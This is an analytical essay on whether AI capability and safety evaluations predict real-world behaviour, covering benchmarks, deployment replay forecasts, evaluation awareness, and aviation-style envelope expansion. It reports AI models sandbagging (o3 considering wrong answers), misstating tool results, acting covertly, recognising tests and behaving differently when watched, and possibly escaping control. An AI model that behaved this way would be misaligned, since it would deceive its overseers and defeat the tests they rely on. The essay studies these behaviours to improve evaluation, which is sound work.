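Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where software can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and software can also score most benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated since 2024 on several measures, but noted that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

METR's main task collection has the same bias. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software scores all of METR's tasks, so they leave little room for judgement about what counts as a good result. None involves working with or against other agents, and few penalise mistakes severely or require the agent to economise on a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that the horizons are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.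 That goes too far, since an agent that can't finish a clean two-day programming task is unlikely to finish a messy one. But success on the clean task doesn't show that the agent could finish the messy one.

Work that passes an automatic check may still be unacceptable. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing faults in real software projects, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the projects' maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond programming, to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons there, but the horizons themselves were very different and the data were less reliable.

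METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Whether AI agents outperform people can also depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's comparison of the two on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement cost $2,500 of their work. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while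 people would have achieved about 4% at the estimated rate. The budget at which agents and people would improve the training time equally was between $0 and $3,300 for these models, and below it the agent is the better value. An evaluator who had tried only small budgets could therefore have predicted the wrong winner at $10,000.

Research is even harder to score, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. For the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers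 had a similar result.

Two failures in two trials are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, by the calculation from the previous section, so we can't learn from this study how often agents fail at research. The study is more informative about where they fail. These agents could do the part of the work that most resembles a benchmark, but their results still didn't satisfy people who knew the question well.

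OpenAI has published figures from many more real tasks that its own researchers give to agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the share that agents completed without help. The last two rows below come from drawing a logistic curve through each pair of percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

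| | March 2026 | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Completed, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which the curve gives 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length at which the curve gives 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% point is far below the working week that METR reports for GPT-6 Astra. The 80% point has hardly moved since March, but it is less certain than the 50% point because it lies well outside the range of 2 to 8 hours. Success also varied widely between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

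Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, adjusted upward for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and that the gap is growing.

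Part of the gap comes from which humans the models are compared with. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A full factor of ten would reduce his figure of 33 to about three. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, OpenAI's figures understate the progress. So METR's horizons are a poor guide to how long a task OpenAI's staff can safely delegate, but OpenAI's internal figures don't refute METR's claim that models have improved quickly on the kind of task it tests.

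### When a model seems unable to do something

Capability measurements can also be too low. An agent that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task. If it fails, the cause may be the prompt, the tools, the time allowed or the scoring. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a system can do but not an upper one.

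One example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software fault called a buffer overflow. In the original evaluation, it succeeded on 5% of the cases. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model a different *scaffold* or *harness*, the software that provides a model's tools and instructions and controls what it sees at each step. With the new scaffold, the model succeeded on 71% of the cases at the first attempt, and on all of them when allowed several attempts.

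A more recent case is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI began releasing the model, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies because the standard harness gives every model the same software. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether the model is unable to solve such puzzles, while the most relevant figure for a customer is the one from the harness closer to their own.

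The effect isn't always so large. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, but all the changes were within METR's wide intervals. Both versions were general-purpose software that METR had already worked to improve. The large jumps came when someone built tools for the particular problem or used features designed for the model.

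Kirgis and colleagues read step-by-step records of agents' actions and found other reasons for low scores. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests. A scoring fault in part of METR's collection had lowered one model's result by 16%. On a benchmark in which agents act as airline staff, faulty and ambiguous tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed five times in a row. In cybersecurity, performance rose steadily each time the limit on how much text an agent could produce was multiplied, so failure at one limit doesn't show that the agent would fail at ten times that limit. A model may also underperform on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 considered giving wrong answers on a physics test because too good a result might be penalised.

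Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and how much this matters depends on the danger. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators need only try harder and more skilfully than criminals would. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, but that evaluations at the time had not achieved it. They see a greater difficulty with a system that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

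Their conclusion is right if an upper limit has to be proven. But a failure to find an ability can still be strong evidence that the model lacks it, depending on how likely the evaluators were to find it if it existed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If their methods would reveal the ability 80% of the time when it exists, and they find nothing, that probability falls to 17%. If their methods would reveal it only 10% of the time, it falls to 47%. Evaluators seldom know how likely their methods are to reveal an ability in a new model. Those who first tested GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows could not have worked this out from their result of 5%.

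## Do safety tests predict how an AI system behaves in use?

A chatbot that can deceive its users may rarely do so. Evaluators who try harder to provoke deception still won't learn how often it happens, because the frequency depends on the situations in which people use the chatbot.

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents built on the same model. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working in that company would have to infer the replacement from a mix of chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It could also act through its tools, whereas the model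 answering the questionnaire only says yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that it is still unsettled whether the answers carry over to actions. Scaffolds also affect models differently. In an experiment in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same scaffold raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged.

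The direct way to check a safety test is to use its results to predict how often a system will misbehave, then release the system and count how often it does. Test designers seldom do this. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark covering 37 behaviours but leaves comparing its results with incident reports and user complaints to future work.

### Replaying real conversations

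OpenAI has compared predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour for its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. They used the fraction of replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model. After its release, they counted the same misbehaviour in real conversations. Because the cut-off conversations are a random sample of what people actually type, nobody has to guess in advance which requests will cause trouble.

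The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. Another AI model labelled the replies using the same instructions before and after release, so the two counts are comparable. However, any misbehaviour that the labelling model overlooks will be missing from both, so a forecast could predict the labels well and still be wrong about how often the model misbehaves.

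The team registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but they were not pre-release predictions.

### How good were the forecasts?

A developer most wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, both methods applied to 13 cases in which the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

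Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had given an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test showed no change while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. A test that always returns zero is a poor guide to real use, but leaving out this one category would raise the difficult prompts' accuracy from 54% to 70%.

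The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Even crude forecasts can achieve a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the rates listed in the study give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, compared with about 0.87 if every rate is assumed to stay where it was with GPT-5.2.

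| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the team's forecasts did not beat this assumption of no change, although the team had expected them to. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, but it can never predict an increase. The replays can predict one, as they did for false claims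 about tools. But before a release, the developer doesn't know which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to prefer.

Some of the error was constant. When the team replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, it found 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low. Comparing one replay with another removes a constant error, which may be why the method was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself.

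The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents the result as if it had searched for it. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and it had risen when it was forecast to fall. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

The researchers looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. If the forecast had failed because users were asking for different things, the error should have disappeared. Most of it remained, so the replays must have differed from real use in some way that mattered. The team suspects the software that generated the replies, which differed slightly from the real product's, and says it has since corrected this. With perfect replays, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.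 A condition nobody had thought to list caused more of the error than the change of users and dates, which was the more obvious concern.

When Williams and colleagues first compared the forecasts with estimates based on the difficult prompts, the forecasts were clearly better in eight of nine categories. The team then found a mistake that had made the estimates worse. After they corrected it, the forecasts were clearly better in six of the nine. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they don't treat the outcome as a confirmation.

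Replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before the model's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because they don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, so two-year-old conversations with much weaker models were still somewhat informative about GPT-5.4.

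All these forecasts go only slightly beyond the tested range, from users of one GPT-5 model to users of the next a few months later. Williams and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the method would still work after a large, abrupt change in what a model can do, such as access to a new set of tools. Like any test of limited size, the method can also miss very rare failures.

### Use that lasts longer than the tests

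The replayed models wrote only one reply each, but some uses go on for hundreds of messages. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A test with a short exchange leaves out this earlier conversation, so a good result doesn't show that the model would respond safely to the same message at the end of a long one.

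The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated model was more than 95% reliable even in longer and harder conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes for cases where the risk emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*), so the company evidently did not consider the problem solved.

Independent researchers have found a similar decline when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that did well on the first message gave fewer safe responses as the conversation went on. The researchers don't attribute this to length alone, because the user also became more persistent. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used ordinary factual questions and found that the effect of length depended on the model and the set-up. When the conversation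 contained misleading material, one model became less accurate and admitted ignorance less often as the conversation grew. Another model improved with length under a different set-up. Because longer conversations can make one model worse and another better, nobody can apply a standard correction for length as physicists can for speed.

The length of a task also matters when a system works alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work on a problem for very long periods. During limited use by OpenAI's staff, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it.

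OpenAI had designed those tests for models that work for shorter periods, so they did not cover the full length of the new model's runs or the mix of situations it met. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met an obstacle, so a test that ended at that point would have missed little, but the new model often kept trying. Checking one action at a time was also no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

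OpenAI then built new tests from what it had observed, and reports that improvement on these was followed by safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the new tests shared the conditions that had caused the trouble. Replaying older records would probably not have given an earlier warning, because the models that produced them gave up sooner and the records therefore contained few relevant runs.

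### Recognising a test

In principle, evaluators could add long runs to their tests, just as a physicist could build a faster accelerator. AI testing also has a difficulty with no counterpart in mechanics, because an AI system may respond to signs of being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognise that it is being tested.

The term doesn't imply that the system is conscious. The software in some Volkswagen diesel cars wasn't conscious, but it recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only then. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) say they make no claim about awareness in any philosophical sense. They are concerned that the test setting has become one of the inputs that affect what a model does.

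Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone would oversee or score its work.

| Source of the records | Labelled as a test when asked | Says so in its reasoning | Metagaming |
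|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The detector distinguished traditional tests from real use almost perfectly, mostly by obvious features of format such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often involved homework or users trying out the model. It rated the replays about as natural as real conversations, which is one of the method's main advantages.

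A detector's verdict does not show that the model noticed anything while answering, because the detector was given the whole record afterwards and asked for a judgement. On the capability tests, the detector was right almost every time, yet the model never wrote in its reasoning that it was in a safety test. It did write this in 26.8% of scheming-test runs, but nearly all of those cases came from one test, which supplied more than half of the runs. In most of the other scheming tests, it did so in less than 5% of runs, and often never.

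A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning can understate how often this happens. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in Claude's internal activity and found them in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test involving destructive code, but in under 1% of real conversations.

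Weaker models are much worse at telling tests from real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 37 freely available models. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.71, and people have scored 0.82 on similar material. To separate a prompt's format from its purpose, the researchers wrote real requests in the style of a benchmark and tests in a casual style. The best score then fell to 0.62. Several models that had seemed to recognise tests fell to about 0.5, so they had been recognising the format.

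### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they appeared to be under observation.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without added sentences about the context. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests with no added sentence. They complied with 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better in tests. But they complied with only 12.2% when told the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models more compliant, one of them by 30 percentage points.

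Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores can overstate how safely a model will behave in use. That may be true of some models, but their averages don't show it, since the models were most careful when told that the request was real. Only 21 of the 140 effects on individual models were large enough to distinguish from chance. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it work this out.

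Researchers can better judge whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour when they alter that recognition directly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in tests for covert behaviour, meaning actions that a model hides from its users. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they inserted reasoning that it was in a test. Anthropic changed the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it mentioned being tested less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model then became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

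However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which the effect varied between models in size and direction. These findings needn't conflict with the others, since the experiments used different models and kinds of misbehaviour. Recognising a test does seem to affect how some models behave in tests for deception, but no one has shown that the effect is general.

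A model's behavior may also depend on the purpose its reasoning attributes to a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its limits. An evaluator who suppresses all talk of tests would suppress both kinds of reasoning, even though their consequences are very different.

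Even an effect confined to a few behaviours could undo a safety claim about them. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

D = (rate in tests) − (rate in use).

Suppose that a model acts covertly in 5% of test runs, and the developer requires a rate below 10% in use. If the model acts covertly less often when it recognises a test, and this lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%. The model therefore passes the test but exceeds the developer's limit in use. The test results would still show that the model *can* act covertly, but they would not be reliable evidence of how rarely it does so in use.

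Developers can't assume that models will stop recognising tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes training runs at more than one company during which models mentioned tests more and more often. This happened in one run even though the researchers had removed all such examples at the start. OpenAI and Apollo found that training a model against scheming reduced its covert behaviour but made it more aware of its situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

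### A test has to be harmless

Some researchers think that evaluators can never remove every sign of a test, because of what they call the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. Developers want evidence that a powerful system won't do serious harm before they release it. Until they have that evidence, they have to test the system where it can't do serious harm, for example with invented email accounts or on a computer cut off from the outside world. To be useful after release, the system has to be able to affect real things, which means it can also damage them. Tests and use therefore always differ in at least this respect, and a sufficiently capable system might detect the difference.

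The argument is most worrying for a system that would misbehave only when confident that the situation was real. Such a system could do great harm without classifying every case correctly, because it could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave in the few cases that no evaluator could have staged.

It is hard to measure whether a system can tell tests from real use, for the same reason. Evaluators would like to compare how it behaves in each before they permit any real use. They can build an imitation of real use, but it also has to be harmless, which makes it another test.

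How much this matters depends on the kind of use. When a model only writes text, a replayed conversation can be word for word the same as a real one up to the moment the model replies. The test is harmless because nobody receives the reply, but the model can't tell that. An agent that acts over many steps, however, sees the results of its actions. Williams and colleagues report that they often couldn't reconstruct the files and services an agent had been using, but that giving an unreleased model access to the live ones could have caused the harms they wanted to forecast.

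The argument also assumes that the system is disposed to behave worse when the stakes are real, since the shift is dangerous only in that case. Otherwise, the shift is another difference between test and use, and perhaps a harmless one. But evaluators can't assume the system lacks this disposition, because that is what they are trying to establish.

Developers have tried to make safety tests more realistic. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in Petri, its tool for automated safety tests, to make them more plausible, and added a classifier to judge realism. Both changes reduced how often models showed signs of recognising the test. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent, with another AI model simulating the agent's tools. They gave the simulator a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only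 access to network services. A third model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

This is strong evidence that harmless tests can look real to one current model reading a finished record. A later model might detect more, and an agent that can explore its surroundings might check things that a model reading a record can't. A model that mentions tests less often may still detect them.

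Another reply is to accept that tests still differ from real use and try to show that current systems can't detect the difference. Researchers have proposed having skilled people, helped by AI tools, work in both realistic tests and real settings and try to tell them apart. This is safe because the developers trust these people. If they fail, a system no more capable than they are would probably fail too. But this is an argument by analogy, and language models already pick up patterns in text that people miss. The method would also be expensive, and it wouldn't work for systems well beyond human experts. Showing that a system does poorly on average also doesn't help much if it needs to recognize only one unmistakable case among a billion.

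Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models examined, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 where guessing scores 0.5. If evaluators know which activity represents a test, they may be able to reduce that activity and see how the model then behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a check of this method. Researchers trained a model to add certain notes to its computer code only when it took the situation for a test, and then made it add them less often by shifting its internal activity towards that of ordinary use.

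In that experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put the behaviour into the model themselves. They don't know it for an ordinary model, and a classifier that seems to detect tests may be detecting their format, as several of Nayan's models did. To be sure that the classifier works in real, dangerous use, researchers would need examples of such use, which they lack. Changing a model's internal activity may also alter more than its recognition of a test.

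Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them separately rated each study on whether it measured the right property, covered all of it, and had external validity (whether its results would hold outside the test). None of the 19 was rated high on external validity. The reviewers judge the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that it supports the concern but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger is improbable.

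Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether a system would escape its developers' control would have to give it a real opportunity to escape. They also think that the artificial settings may lead people to underestimate the risk. People could equally overestimate it, because some of these studies place models in contrived situations that ordinary users would hardly ever create. The ratings also involve judgement and cover models released up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than those now in use.

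## How should a tested range be stated and extended?

A fully realistic test of an aeroplane at its highest speed is dangerous too, because the wings may break. Test pilots can still do it responsibly by approaching that speed gradually. The combinations of speed, altitude and load at which an aircraft can safely fly make up its *flight envelope*. Its makers start by testing a small part of the envelope and extend the tested part in steps, which they call *envelope expansion*.

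One of the main dangers is flutter, a vibration in which the passing air feeds energy into a wing faster than the structure can absorb it. At low speed, a wing that is shaken soon stops vibrating. The damping measures how quickly the vibration dies away, and flutter begins when the damping falls to zero. Engineers calculate the damping at each speed before the first flight. The pilot then flies at one speed while a device shakes the wing slightly, and the engineers compare the measured damping with their calculation before they allow the next speed.

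Suppose engineers testing an aircraft predicted damping of 6%, 5% and 4% at 300, 320 and 340 knots, and measured 6%, 5% and 2.5%. The aircraft was safe at all three speeds, but the last measurement shows that the calculation has gone wrong. Damping fell by 2.5 percentage points over the last 20 knots, and another such fall would bring it to zero at 360 knots. If the engineers had checked only whether the aircraft survived, they would have cleared it for that speed. They should stop at 340 knots until they know why the damping was lower than predicted.

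American rules also require a margin for airliners, whose designs must be free of flutter up to 15% above their design dive speed, which is already faster than airlines may fly them. Aerodynamic forces grow roughly as the square of the airspeed, so this margin allows for forces about 32% greater than those at the design dive speed.

### Operational design domains

The *operational design domain* of an automated driving system is the set of conditions in which its developers have designed it to run, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. When Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the car could drive itself on suitable motorways in heavy traffic, in daylight, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The company later obtained approval for 95 kilometres per hour, a speed at which the car has 2.5 times as much kinetic energy as it has at 60.

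A car can check most of these conditions with its cameras, a rain sensor and a map. When it is about to leave its domain, it can stop or signal the driver to take over.

In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its developers had intended after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. The street, speed and weather were within the car's domain, but a list of such conditions would probably not have included a person trapped under the car.

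Both methods work best when engineers know which conditions matter and when the system shows some warning before it fails. Even aircraft don't always show warning, since some kinds of flutter begin abruptly. Developers of language models are much worse off, because nobody has a list of the features of a request that affect a model's answer, and a model may refuse a thousand requests without any visible sign that it will comply with the next. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured are probably the nearest equivalent to damping, because they can rise before a dangerous answer appears, but they warn only of the behaviour that someone chose to measure.

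### What NIST and the EU ask of developers

NIST, the American standards institute, released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Measure 2.5 of the framework asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document "limitations of the generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". These conditions can differ from the tested range. For example, if a developer trains a model on Portuguese text but tests it only in English, Portuguese is within the conditions of development but outside the tested range.

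The companion playbook comes closer to describing an operational design domain. NIST's *Measure*, the chapter on testing, advises developers to define a system's operating conditions and limits, and to log the inputs when someone tries to use it beyond its "range of system validity". They can then warn users, ask a person to review the result, and modify the system over time to extend the range. This advice is sensible for a system that reads X-rays from one type of scanner, but harder to follow for a chatbot, which has no equivalent of a rain sensor to detect an unfamiliar kind of question. In mid-2026 NIST was revising the framework and planned to update the playbook afterwards, so the wording may change.

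The European Union's provisions are more detailed but apply to fewer models. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. Developers can choose to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance, though doing so is not conclusive evidence of it. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

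The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on the most advanced models. This part requires evaluations to match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. For example, evaluators should give the model equivalent tools and scaffolding. The developer must consider the products it plans to build and any known uses of similar models that it can't rule out for its own. Evaluators must be at least as skilled at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. One way to support external validity under the code is to document the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is.

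Before release, the developer must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also describe any reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are, in effect, the limits of the justification's domain of validity. As with Feynman's spinning tops, though, the developer can list only the conditions it has thought of.

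The code also allows extrapolation from one model to another, by letting a developer skip independent outside evaluations of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. This seems reasonable for capabilities, since a model with less knowledge of biology than its predecessor is probably no more useful for making a weapon. It is less reassuring about behaviour. For example, the models that made more errors after being trained to sound warm kept almost the same benchmark scores.

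### Evaluation Cards

Readers can work out a tested range only if someone publishes the test conditions. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record of these conditions in *Evaluation Cards* and have built a public tool that fills it in from existing sources. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

Each score on a card has a full path that shows what it measures. For instance, a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on only one part, "advanced math", of the MATH-500 benchmark. The cards also flag missing settings, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length, and show whether a result comes from the developer or an outsider and whether results from different sources are comparable.

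In 96.5% of cases, the published result lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, outsiders had recorded 16.6% of these settings and developers none. Only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Unrecorded settings are a likely reason. If so, such settings affect scores even within the tested range.

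A missing setting doesn't show that a test was bad, because the developer may have recorded it privately. Even a complete card mostly describes the test itself, so a reader still has to check whether the test's conditions resemble the intended use. Cards are voluntary, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately accept partial ones because few people used earlier forms that required every field.

### Staged release

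Developers can extend a model's tested range by releasing it to a few users first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. The EU code lists this among its examples of safety measures. As with envelope expansion, the size of each step matters. If n uses produce no serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that limit, a next stage with k times as many uses would produce

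(3/n) × kn = 3k

failures on average. A developer who increases use tenfold at each stage therefore risks about 30 failures in the next one, and a developer who doubles it risks about six, however large n is. Thirty rude replies may be acceptable, while six sets of working instructions for a weapon would not be.

Staged release mainly extends the tested range to more uses, and to some of the variety in what people type. The developer learns little about attackers from it if the first users are people the developer has vetted. It also depends on being able to withdraw access, which a developer can do while the model runs only on its own computers but not after people have downloaded it.

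### Monitoring after release

The calculation for staged release assumes that the developer notices every failure. If people notice and report only a fraction d of failures, and there are no reports after n uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(dn). With 100,000 uses and no reports, the limit is 0.003% if people report every failure, but 0.06% if they report one in 20.

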